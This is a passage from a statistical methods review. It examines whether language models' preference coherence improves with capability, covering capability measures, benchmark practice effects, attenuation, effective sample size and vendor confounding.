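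There is no sign that the team chose its main capability measure, the Intelligence Index, to make the trend look stronger. Of the seven measures, it gives the weakest trend for preference strength and the second weakest for cycles.

The six extra rows are not independent confirmations, however. They all use the same 20 cycle rates or a subset of them, so an unusual value for one model affects nearly every row. The other capability measures also rank the models much as the Intelligence Index does, with Spearman correlations from 0.75 for the LMArena rating to 0.97 for both GPQA Diamond and the Coding Index. If the index gives a clear trend, a measure that puts the models in almost the same order will nearly always give one too.

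GPQA Diamond and the Coding Index both rank the models in nearly the same order as the Intelligence Index, yet they give the strongest and the weakest trends for cycles. This may be because the GPQA row includes only 15 models. Wang and colleagues took the GPQA and Epoch scores from Epoch AI, which had no entry for some of their models, including Grok 4.1, Qwen3.5 27B, Mistral Large and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that they used.

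Leaving out a few models can change a correlation a lot. Suppose five models have capability values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and cycle probabilities of 12, 9, 12, 4 and 2 per cent. The correlation is −0.86. If a database lacks the middle model, which lies well above the trend line, the correlation among the other four is almost −1. Two of the models missing from Epoch AI's data, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash, strongly favour whichever Quora question comes second. This bias tends to produce extra cycles, so leaving these models out may well have made the trend look tidier.

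Wang and colleagues compare correlations from samples of 15 or 16 models with the Intelligence Index's correlation for all 20, so any difference could come from the capability measure or the sample. Recomputing the index's correlation for the same 15 or 16 models would separate the two effects. The differences between the correlations are also small relative to their uncertainty. If the models were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about −0.94 to −0.53 for GPQA Diamond and −0.84 to −0.28 for the Coding Index. The researchers say they have too few models to tell which measure fits best.

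The choice of capability measure matters more on the GDPval tasks, where the correlation with log cycle probability ranges from −0.41 for release date to −0.63 for GPQA Diamond and the Epoch index. With 20 independent models, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.44 for a p-value below 0.05, so anyone who used only release date would have found no significant trend.

### Capability or the calendar

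Release dates are public for almost every model, including closed ones, although a vendor may update a model without changing its name. Training data and methods change over time along with capability, so a trend over release dates can support a forecast but doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

On the Quora questions, release date predicts cycles about as well as the Intelligence Index does, with correlations of −0.69 and −0.67. It is natural to ask whether the index still predicts coherence among models of the same age. A partial correlation estimates this:

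partial r = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

In this formula, r₁ is the correlation between cycles and the index, r₂ is the correlation between cycles and date, and r₃ is the correlation between the index and date. Suppose r₃ is 0.75, which is as low as any rank correlation Wang and colleagues report between the index and another measure. The partial correlation between cycles and the index, holding date fixed, is then −0.32, and the one between cycles and date, holding the index fixed, is −0.38. With 20 independent models, each would need a magnitude above about 0.46 to be significant. Both weaken as r₃ increases, to −0.22 and −0.31 when it is 0.85.

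We can't separate capability from calendar time using the Quora results. The GDPval results hint that capability matters more, since the Coding Index does better there than release date (−0.62 against −0.41). But the LMArena rating reaches only −0.48, and 20 models are too few to rely much on such differences. A better test would include both models released at the same time with very different capabilities and models of similar capability released years apart.

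### Capability as a hidden quantity

Since compute is often secret and single benchmarks are unreliable, researchers have tried to infer capability from the pattern of scores across many benchmarks. The best-known attempt, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), applies principal component analysis to the scores of 77 open base models from 21 families. This method finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, then the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining differences, and so on.

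The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation and the first three for about 97 per cent. The first was roughly an overall average, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family, a component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log C + ν

S is the model's capability on that component and C is its training compute. The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families. For the first component, this line explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the families with a consistent training recipe and comparable compute figures.

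Suppose two families both gain 2 units of capability for every tenfold increase in compute, but family B starts 1 unit higher than family A. Family B then reaches any given capability with about a third of the compute, because 10^(1/2) is about 3.2. If coherence depends only on capability, the two families fall on one line when plotted against capability but on two parallel lines when plotted against compute. With only a few models from each family, the gap between the parallel lines could easily look like noise and make a real trend hard to see.

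This approach can place a model on the capability axis without a compute figure. Ruan and colleagues could therefore include GPT-4, whose compute is secret, and they predicted its performance on agent tasks from the results of weaker models. A researcher could study coherence the same way by replacing the agent score with a coherence score.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, questions the usual interpretation of the components as measures of capability. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns argues that model size affects benchmark results so strongly that the main component becomes a proxy for size. He also objects that principal component analysis does not account for measurement error, so it treats flukes and mislabelled questions as part of capability.

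In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, a language model's size helps to determine several hidden capabilities, and these determine its benchmark scores, with some error. The structured capabilities model fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than the factor models that psychologists use. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

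If Kearns is right, a trend against the first component and a trend against size may be the same finding. It would still be true that higher-scoring models are more coherent, but it would be much harder to say that capability produces coherence, because size could produce both. His argument is weaker for a sample like Wang and colleagues', where newer training methods can separate size from capability, as they did for Qwen 3.8 27B.

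Later work also casts doubt on measuring capability with a single number. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that skill-specific patterns, which vary between benchmarks and model families, describe scaling better than any single aggregate law. Coherence might then rise with reasoning skill but not with factual knowledge, for example, and a composite index would hide the difference.

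Missing scores are a practical obstacle to all these methods. Ruan and colleagues had a nearly complete table. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a much broader one with 76.7 per cent of its entries missing. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) still uses principal components as measures of capability, but 42 of the 290 scores for its ten main models are estimates. Estimating a score keeps a model in the sample, which avoids the problem with Wang and colleagues' smaller samples, but it adds some error to the model's horizontal position, which the analysis should take into account.

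### Models that have practised for the test

Two equally able models can get different benchmark scores because one was trained on more material resembling the benchmark. This is called training on the test task. It can happen even if the model never saw the actual questions, so removing leaked questions from the training data doesn't solve the problem. *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) showed that models differ in how well prepared they are for popular benchmarks, and that this distorts comparisons between them. Zhang and colleagues build on this work.

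Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by giving every model the same practice. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of each model on practice material and then tested that copy. They trained 1,464 copies in all, from models no larger than 14 billion parameters. The average Kendall correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.51 to 0.74, so two benchmarks ranked about 87 per cent of model pairs in the same order, up from about 75 per cent.

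Some models' ranks changed a lot after practice. On a question-answering test called NQ-Open, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 rose from 50th to 16th, while the older and much smaller GPT-2 1.5B fell from 36th to 48th. A researcher who had used the original NQ-Open scores to measure capability would have put these two models in the wrong order.

The effect of exam practice on a coherence trend depends on which models had it. Suppose two models are equally able and have the same cycle rate, but exam practice raises one model's mark from 60 to 70. On a plot of cycle rate against exam mark, that model's point moves ten marks to the right at the same height. If such shifts are random across models, they make the trend harder to see. But newer models may have had both more exam practice and better training as assistants, and that assistant training could itself reduce cycles. Models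 with higher marks would then tend to have fewer cycles, so a trend would appear even among models of equal ability.

Equal practice also made the benchmarks look more like measures of one thing. The first principal component's share of the variation in scores rose from 69 to 85 per cent, and among Qwen models it reached 93 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller components in the original scores reflect how much each model had trained for each kind of task. The first component was closely related to training compute both before and after practice, which fits Kearns's view that this component mostly tracks scale.

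Outsiders can't apply this treatment to most closed models, because it requires training each model further. They can instead use tests with private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis raised the share of such tests in its Intelligence Index from 20 to 40 per cent in version 4.2, and to 45 per cent in version 4.3. Vendors can't easily train on the questions in these tests, but they can still train on similar tasks.

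### Noise in the axis

Random error in the capability values weakens a correlation, and so does random error in the coherence scores. The standard formula for this weakening, called attenuation, is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of capability × reliability of coherence)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between models. If true coherence scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, the reliability is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. With a reliability of 0.8 for the capability measure, a true correlation of −0.80 would appear as

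−0.80 × √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ −0.68

This is close to what Wang and colleagues found with the Intelligence Index, so their result is compatible with a noticeably stronger underlying relationship. A researcher who knows the reliabilities can use the formula to estimate the underlying correlation from the observed one, but the estimate is rough. Wang and colleagues' observed correlation of −0.67 would become −0.79, while the strong end of its confidence interval, −0.86, would become −1.01, which is impossible because a correlation can't be below −1.

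Saturation weakens the observed correlation through the same formula, by lowering the exam's reliability. Suppose an exam has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. Its reliability is about 0.99 among models whose true marks vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.5 among leading models whose true marks vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If coherence has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of −0.80 would appear as −0.54 among the leading models. Two teams could therefore find trends of different strength, even with the same true correlation, because one used an exam that was too easy for its models.

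Attenuation could also explain differences between the axes in Wang and colleagues' results. The correlation is −0.74 for the style-controlled LMArena rating and −0.64 for the Coding Index, both with 20 models. Even if the true correlations were identical, reliabilities of 0.95 for the rating and 0.71 for the Coding Index would produce that gap. The gap therefore doesn't establish that coherence has more to do with pleasing human judges than with writing code.

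The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. That assumption can fail when both measures use the same format. MMLU and most coherence tests, for example, ask the model to choose between labelled options. A model that tends to pick a particular position can lose marks on MMLU and form extra cycles in the coherence test. This makes the model look both less capable and less coherent, which can strengthen the correlation or even create one. Researchers can check for this by measuring capability with tests that have no answer options, such as coding tasks.

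## How many independent models does a trend rest on?

With only 20 models, Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.67 has a wide confidence interval, even if capability is measured perfectly and the models are all independent. Results from related models partly repeat the same information, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

### Precision if the models were independent

A correlation can't go below −1, so an estimate of −0.67 has more room to be wrong in the direction of zero. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by converting the correlation to a scale that has no limits:

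z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n independent models, z roughly follows a bell curve with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of −0.67 becomes a z of −0.81, and 20 models give a standard error of 1/√17, or 0.243. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for z of −1.29 to −0.34, which converts back to a range of correlations from −0.86 to −0.32.

The same formula shows which trends a study would probably miss. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when a real correlation of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For 80 per cent power, the true z must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The significance threshold is at 1.96 standard errors, and the true z must be another 0.84 beyond it for four samples in five to pass. With 20 models, this means a z of 0.68, or a correlation of about 0.59.

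If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 20 models would find a significant trend only about a quarter of the time. Any trend it found would be exaggerated, because with 20 models an observed correlation must be at least 0.44 to be significant. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80 per cent power takes about 85 independent models.

| Independent models | 95% interval around an observed −0.67 | Smallest true correlation with 80% power |
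|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.96 to 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 10 | −0.91 to −0.07 | 0.79 |
| 16 | −0.88 to −0.26 | 0.65 |
| 20 | −0.86 to −0.32 | 0.59 |
| 40 | −0.81 to −0.45 | 0.43 |

The formula is only approximate, especially for a sample as small as six.

### Configurations, models and vendors

Ajayi and colleagues' 16 configurations use ten sets of weights (parameter values) from six vendors. According to the table, the smallest correlation their study could reliably detect is 0.65 if we count configurations, 0.79 if we count sets of weights, and 0.92 if we count vendors.

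Sixteen overstates the number of independent models, because switching reasoning on doesn't create a new model. Across the six models that the team tested both ways, strict monotonicity scores with and without reasoning correlate at 0.84, so a model's second score adds little information about how it differs from other models. The pairs are still very useful for studying the effect of reasoning, since each compares a model with itself, but there are only six.

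The team also measured how well the strength of a statement predicts a model's choices in comparisons held back from the fitting, and reports that this score has a correlation of 0.81 with strict monotonicity across the 16 configurations. The uncertainty in that correlation depends on how many independent models the configurations amount to. The 95 per cent interval would be 0.53 to 0.93 if all 16 were independent, but 0.37 to 0.95 if they carried only as much information as ten independent models.

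Even ten may be too many to count as independent models, because GLM-4.5 Base is an earlier training stage of GLM-4.5-Hybrid and three others are different sizes of GPT-5.4. But six is probably too few, because models from one vendor can differ a lot. The right number lies in between and depends on how closely the models are related.

### How models come to be related

The most closely related models share weights. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 further, and both R1 and V3 are among Wang and colleagues' 20 models. A distilled model is related to the model it imitates even if the two share no weights. Different vendors also train their models on much of the same public text. They read the same papers, copy successful training recipes and hire staff from one another, so a method that makes a model's choices more consistent can spread through the industry within a few releases.

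Vendors don't document all of this, so researchers have tried to reconstruct it from models' outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, measured how similar the outputs of 111 open and 45 closed models were and used the results to draw family trees, which largely matched the known relationships. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree from models' behaviour, partly to find undocumented relationships.

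These methods find close relatives better than whole families. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the probabilities of the single tokens they produce. For 59.5 per cent of 163 models, the most similar model came from the same documented family, compared with 18.4 per cent expected by chance. But sorting the models into 19 groups barely recovered the families, partly because one label grouped unrelated vendors together. *TokenPrint* (2026) suggests using such similarities as leads for more targeted tests, which seems reasonable.

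A test of ancestry can also miss models that are related through distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) evaluates methods for detecting whether one model descends from another, and it counts distilled models as non-descendants. This is reasonable for tracing weights, but a distilled model may have learned to make choices like its teacher's, so treating the two as independent could overstate the evidence for a coherence trend.

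### Models that make the same mistakes

The best evidence that models from different vendors resemble one another comes from their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

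However, two unrelated models could give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair's agreement on wrong answers with that of other models on the same question.

Studies of free writing face a similar problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models converge on the same ideas. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed the original study's similarity threshold even when the answers expressed different ideas. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this.

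Kim and colleagues' comparisons between pairs of models are more informative than the overall rate of agreement, because tempting wrong answers affect every pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with other factors held fixed, sharing a vendor raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a vendor added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on errors about 13 points more often than two average models did. Accurate models made similar mistakes even when their vendors and architectures differed.

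Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent and chose evenly among the wrong options, they would give the same answer 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 76 per cent of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives each option.

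Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity still rose strongly with accuracy. Fine-tuned copies and distillation within a company can't explain this, although distillation from another company's model could.

Even a correlation between errors can come largely from the test format. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in 24 models' errors that overall skill didn't explain. The largest, a preference for certain answer letters, depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali linked the small remainder to that model and to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

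### Shared answers and shared residuals

None of this proves that a coherence trend rests on fewer independent models than it seems to. The uncertainty of a trend depends on its residuals, the vertical distances between the models' points and the fitted line. Relatedness affects this uncertainty if related models tend to have similar residuals, for example if one vendor's models all form more cycles than their capability predicts.

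Models can give very similar answers and still have unrelated residuals. Wang and colleagues found that the 20 models had similar preferences among the Quora questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.63 between pairs of models. But two models with the same preference ranking can have very different cycle probabilities if one makes nearly the same choice every time and the other's choices vary. Conversely, two models with opposite preferences can both have too many cycles because both tend to pick the first option.

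Related models don't necessarily have similar coherence either. GLM-4.5 Base and GLM-4.5-Hybrid scored 10.1 and 79.5 per cent on strict monotonicity without reasoning, close to the lowest and highest scores that Ajayi and colleagues found. Some of this gap may come from the team using a different method to read the base model's answers, but the gap suggests that the later stages of training can change coherence a great deal.

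To find out whether residuals are related, researchers have to calculate them and check whether models from the same vendor tend to fall on the same side of the trend line. Wang and colleagues have released their models' responses and score tables, so others can run this check on their trend. It would give only a rough answer, because their 20 models include just 17 pairs from the same vendor.

### What related models do to the slope

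Suppose every vendor supplies the same number of models, m. Compared with independent models, the variance of the slope grows by a factor of

variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρₑ

Here ρₓ is the correlation in capability between models from the same vendor, and ρₑ is the correlation between their residuals. Dividing the number of models by the inflation gives the effective number of models, which is the number of independent models that would give the same precision.

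With both correlations at 0.5, ten vendors with two models each give an inflation of 1 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25, so the 20 models count as 16 independent ones. Three vendors with eight models each give 1 + 7 × 0.25 = 2.75, so their 24 models count as fewer than nine. Adding more models from the same three vendors would help very little, because the effective number could never exceed 12.

The two correlations are multiplied because shared residuals change the slope only if the models that share them also have similar capability. If one vendor's models are all highly capable and unusually coherent, they raise one end of the fitted line. If they are spread over the whole capability range, the same extra coherence raises both ends and hardly changes the slope.

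When all of a vendor's models have the same capability, ρₓ is 1 and the formula becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This is the standard design effect for an average, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to related test prompts. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. For example, 25 prompts per group with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that make a similar correction for related questions. But these corrections apply to each model's own score, not to the relationships between models.

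Similarities between models from the same vendor do little to reduce the effective size of Wang and colleagues' sample. Their Anthropic models score 19, 37, 44 and 53 on the Intelligence Index, and their OpenAI models score 24, 38, 47 and 57, so each vendor covers most of the range. Across all ten vendors, ρₓ is only about 0.04. Because the vendors supplied different numbers of models, m becomes an average weighted towards the larger vendors, here 2.7. Even if all models from the same vendor had identical residuals, the inflation would be only 1 + 1.7 × 0.04, or about 1.07, and the 20 models would still be equivalent to almost 19 independent ones.

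Vendor clustering could matter more for Mazeika and colleagues' list of 33 models, because Alibaba and Meta supplied 23 of them. The weighted average is 9.1 models per vendor, so with both correlations at 0.5 the inflation would be about 3, and the 33 models would count as about 11 independent ones. But Alibaba's models come in seven sizes per generation and probably differ a lot in capability, which would lower ρₓ. If ρₓ were as low as in Wang and colleagues' sample, the 33 models would count as about 28.

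Relationships across vendors could be a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that capable models resemble one another even when they come from different vendors, and Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in preferences. On the GDPval tasks, stronger models tended to agree more with other strong models, and weaker models with other weak ones. Similar models therefore sit close together on the capability axis, and this arrangement affects a slope most.

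Suppose we divide Wang and colleagues' models into four groups of five by their index scores. Within these groups ρₓ is about 0.9. If ρₑ were 0.2, the 20 models would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the interval for the correlation of −0.67 would widen to roughly −0.90 to −0.14. If ρₑ were 0.5, they would provide about as much as seven, and the interval would include zero. We can't tell from the plot which value of ρₑ is right, because shared residuals among models of similar capability look just like a bend in the true relationship.

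Researchers have often calculated very small effective numbers for panels of language models that judge or classify things. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models gave only about two effective votes on whether an answer was right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an effective number of about 4.7 for 16 judges from five families, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports about 1.6 for five models.

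These numbers do not apply to a coherence trend. A panel combines its members' votes, so a mistake they all make survives in the result, but an error that raises every model's coherence score equally moves the trend line up without changing its slope. Li and colleagues stress that an effective number makes sense only for a stated purpose. The same 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 independent human labels for estimating how people's answers are distributed, but 4.2 to 6.5 when the researchers measured the diversity of the judges' errors.

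Some researchers already account for the relatedness of models when they study capability. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of knowledge in many languages, gives each model family its own starting level and slope against size. According to its appendix, treating related models as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Such methods work less well with only a few families.

### The same problem in biology

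Biologists met this problem when they compared species. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that species are not independent data points, because they inherit many traits from common ancestors. In his worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20, and each group descends from its own recent ancestor. Suppose one ancestor happened to have a larger body and a larger brain than the other. Body and brain size might be unrelated within each group, yet a plot of all 40 species would show two clouds and a strong correlation. An ordinary test would count 40 independent data points, but the correlation comes from a single difference between two ancestors.

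Felsenstein's solution was to compare differences. Two sister species have evolved separately since they split, so any difference between them arose after that. His method works down the family tree from the living species to their ancestors, estimating each ancestor's traits and taking the difference at every split. A tree of 40 species gives 39 differences, called independent contrasts. Dividing each by the square root of its expected variance makes them comparable, and the biologist then checks whether species that evolved larger bodies also tended to evolve larger brains.

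The same argument applies to language models. If one vendor's models are all capable and coherent while another's are all weak and incoherent, we learn little about whether capability and coherence go together by adding more models from either vendor. Comparing related models, such as two sizes of one model, removes the effect of whatever they have in common.

Felsenstein's method is harder to apply to language models because it needs a tree, in which every species has one parent lineage. A language model can have several parents, since it may take its weights from one model, be trained on the answers of another vendor's model, and use a training recipe from a third. The models' ancestry therefore forms a network, with no single split after which two models developed separately.

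The trees researchers have drawn for language models also lack some information the method needs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that PhyloLM's trees have no root and place every model at the tip of a branch, so they can't show which model came from which. The ancestors of living species are usually extinct, but a model and its direct ancestor can both appear in one study, as DeepSeek V3 and R1 nearly do. Felsenstein also assumed that traits drift at random along each branch, but a vendor can deliberately change a model's behaviour in a single release.

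Languages may be a closer comparison than species, since they inherit much from their ancestors but also borrow from their neighbours. Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, estimate how closely languages are related on a continuous scale instead of only sorting them into families. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that simpler corrections ignore the structure within a family, while methods based on a family tree struggle when a study covers several families with no demonstrated common ancestor. *Looking forward* (2025) describes recent attempts to model the relationships that don't fit a tree.

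Both difficulties would arise in coherence studies. Vendors often train their main models from scratch, so the model families may have no common ancestor, even though the models have learned from the same text and sometimes from one another.

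## Can differences between families and vendors create or hide a trend?

Related models make a trend less certain than it looks. Differences between families or vendors can be a bigger problem, because they can create a trend that no single family shows or hide one that every family shows.

Suppose vendor A has three models with capability values of 20, 30 and 40 and cycle probabilities of 10, 11 and 12 per cent. Vendor B has three with capability values of 50, 60 and 70 and cycle probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 per cent. Within each vendor, cycle probability rises by 0.1 percentage points per point of capability, so the more capable models are less coherent. But a single line fitted through all six points falls by 0.18 percentage points per point of capability, and the correlation is −0.76. A researcher who ignored the vendors would conclude that coherence improves with capability. This reversal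 is an example of Simpson's paradox.

A real trend can also disappear when vendors are pooled. Suppose the capability values are the same, but the cycle probabilities are 6, 5 and 4 per cent for vendor A's models and 7, 6 and 5 per cent for vendor B's. Within each vendor, the cycle probability falls by 0.1 percentage points per point of capability, but the line fitted to all six models is almost flat, with a correlation of 0.05.

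### Separating the two slopes

A regression can estimate the trend within families and the trend between them at the same time:

yᵢⱼ = a + W(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + B x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the coherence score of model i in family j, xᵢⱼ is its capability, and x̄ⱼ is the average capability of family j. W is the slope within families, and B is the slope between family averages. The family effect uⱼ is how far family j lies above or below the line through the family averages, and eᵢⱼ is the error for the individual model.

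In the first example, a is 19, W is 0.1 and B is −0.267. Vendor A's best model scores 10 points above its family average of 30. For this model, the formula gives 19 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.267 × 30, or 12 per cent, which matches the model's actual cycle probability.

The pooled slope, meaning the slope of a single line through all the models, is a weighted average of W and B. The weights are the shares of the variation in capability that lie within and between families. In the example these are 23 and 77 per cent:

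0.23 × 0.1 + 0.77 × (−0.267) ≈ −0.18

B can reflect anything that differs between families, such as training data, assistant training or age, so W is better evidence for the causal claim. The pooled slope is fine for simply describing the models on the market.

The two slopes also need different data. A line through two family averages always fits perfectly, so we can't tell from the example how uncertain B is. To estimate that, we would need more families, not more sizes from each vendor. W needs families with several models, because a family with only one contributes nothing to it.

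In Wang and colleagues' data, about 46 per cent of the variation in models' Intelligence Index scores lies within vendors, twice the share in the invented example. By the same calculation, if cycles had no trend within vendors, the slope between vendors would have to be nearly twice the pooled slope to produce their result. That is possible, but it would take large differences between vendors. Five of the ten vendors supplied only one model, so all the evidence about W comes from the other five.

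The formula assumes that every family has the same W, which may be wrong. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy in several languages, found that accuracy rose with size in all four families tested, but at different rates. On the Arabic questions, Google's Gemma 3 models rose from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1 per cent at 27 billion. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models gained 20.8 points between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, then only 1.9 more by 32 billion. Someone who tested only the larger Qwen models would have found almost no trend. A regression with a separate slope for each family, like the one in *INCLUDE-2.0*, allows for different rates but needs models of several sizes from each family.

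### Families of languages and families of models

Linguists have used this kind of analysis on much larger samples. *Computational Typology* works through two examples. The first uses 422 languages to test whether those that put grammatical markers at the front of words (prefixes) also tend to put words like "in" before the noun (prepositions) instead of after it (postpositions). They do. Of the strongly prefixing languages, 92 per cent use prepositions, compared with 21 per cent of the strongly suffixing ones. The second uses 1,182 languages to test whether languages with more speakers have a larger number of distinct sounds.

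The table gives the correlations, with 95 per cent credible intervals in brackets. Given the model and the data, each interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true correlation.

| Analysis | Prefixes and prepositions | Speakers and sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring families | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) |
| Between families | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) |
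| Within families | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| Within families, using a full family tree | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

Both pairs of features are clearly correlated between families. For prefixes and prepositions, the simple family model gave an interval for the correlation within families that includes almost every possible value. A more detailed model, which used a tree of how closely the languages are related, gave a positive correlation. So an inconclusive estimate within families isn't evidence that there is no trend.

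For speakers and sounds, the correlation within families is close to zero, much as in the invented example, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a very weak correlation. Jäger, who wrote the study, concludes that a third factor, probably geography combined with historical accident, produced the correlation between families.

A few studies of language models have also measured trends within families. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compares models' internal activity with recordings of people's brains. It warns that pooling families mixes the effect of size with those of training data and design, so it also reports trends within two families. The match improved with size in both, with correlations of 0.90 for five Gemma 3 models and 0.89 for six Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen result depends heavily on the two largest models, but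 the agreement between the families makes a real effect of size more believable.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) measured a property of models' internal workings called observability. It found large differences between families but no steady trend within them. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the score rose from 0.215 to 0.275, fell to 0.214 and rose again to 0.237. An analysis that treated repeated measurements of the same model as independent found a clear effect of size, but the main analysis, which grouped the measurements by model, found no significant effect (p = 0.285).

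### Three sizes of GPT-5.4

Of the main preference studies that test this directly, only Ajayi and colleagues compare three sizes within one family, with reasoning on and off. The table shows the strict monotonicity of GPT-5.4 in per cent.

| Reasoning | Nano | Mini | Standard | Fitted rise per size step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 25.3 | 54.1 | 41.3 | 8.0 points |
| On | 58.2 | 74.3 | 58.6 | 0.2 points |

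With three equally spaced sizes, the fitted slope is half the difference between the largest model's score and the smallest's. The score of Mini, the middle size, has no effect on the slope, even though it is the highest in both modes. The slope of 8.0 describes the results badly because coherence rose by 28.8 points from the smallest model to Mini and then fell by 12.8 from Mini to the largest.

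Reasoning helped the smallest model most, adding 32.9 points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for Standard. As a result, the rise with size nearly vanishes when reasoning is on. Mixing the modes can change both the size and the direction of the trend, even across these three sizes of one model. With reasoning on only for Standard, the scores would be 25.3, 54.1 and 58.6, and the fitted line would rise by about 17 points per step. With reasoning on only for Nano and Mini, it would fall by about 8 points per step.

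Three sizes can't establish a trend in either direction. The usual 95 per cent interval for the slope without reasoning runs from about −145 to 161 points per step, on a scale from 0 to 100. Even a rise at every step would have a two-sided p-value of one in three, because three models can be ordered in only six ways. The parameter counts are also secret, so the step from Nano to Mini may be much larger or smaller than the step from Mini to Standard.

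Mini's lead over Standard does appear in both modes, however, so it is unlikely to be an accident of a single run.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation could explain this lead, by making a small model more coherent than its teacher. If so, a smaller model could lose some coherence because of its size but gain some from distillation. A flat line across the three sizes would then hide a real effect of size. But distillation alone doesn't explain why Nano scores so far below Mini, unless OpenAI trained the two differently. A developer could test this by training the same small model twice, once on a larger model's outputs and once without them.

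### Reasoning as a confounder

A confounder is a third factor that affects both of the things a researcher is comparing, and so can make them appear related. Reasoning could be a confounder in Wang and colleagues' study, where the weakest models all ran without it and the strongest all had it available. The average index score is 26 for the nine models that never reason and 42 for the 11 that always or sometimes do. The correlation between reasoning and the index is about 0.55.

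Models that reason also tend to have a weaker habit of choosing an option by its position. Wang and colleagues measure this habit in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. On the Quora questions, it averages 94 points for models that reason and 230 for those that don't. At those averages, a model choosing between two questions it likes equally would pick the favoured position about 63 per cent of the time with reasoning and 79 per cent without. The gap is wider on the GDPval tasks, where the habit averages 101 points with reasoning and 417 without, or about 64 and 92 per cent. Because a strong position habit adds cycles, reasoning may be lowering the cycle rates of the more capable models.

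A simple difference between models that reason and models that don't can't account for all of the trend. Given the correlation of −0.67 between the index and log cycle probability, and the 0.55 above, the partial correlation with reasoning mode held fixed can't be weaker than about −0.46, however strongly reasoning and cycles are correlated. But −0.46 is right at the threshold for significance with 20 independent models, and "reasoning or not" is a crude measure, because models that reason may do so for very different lengths of time.

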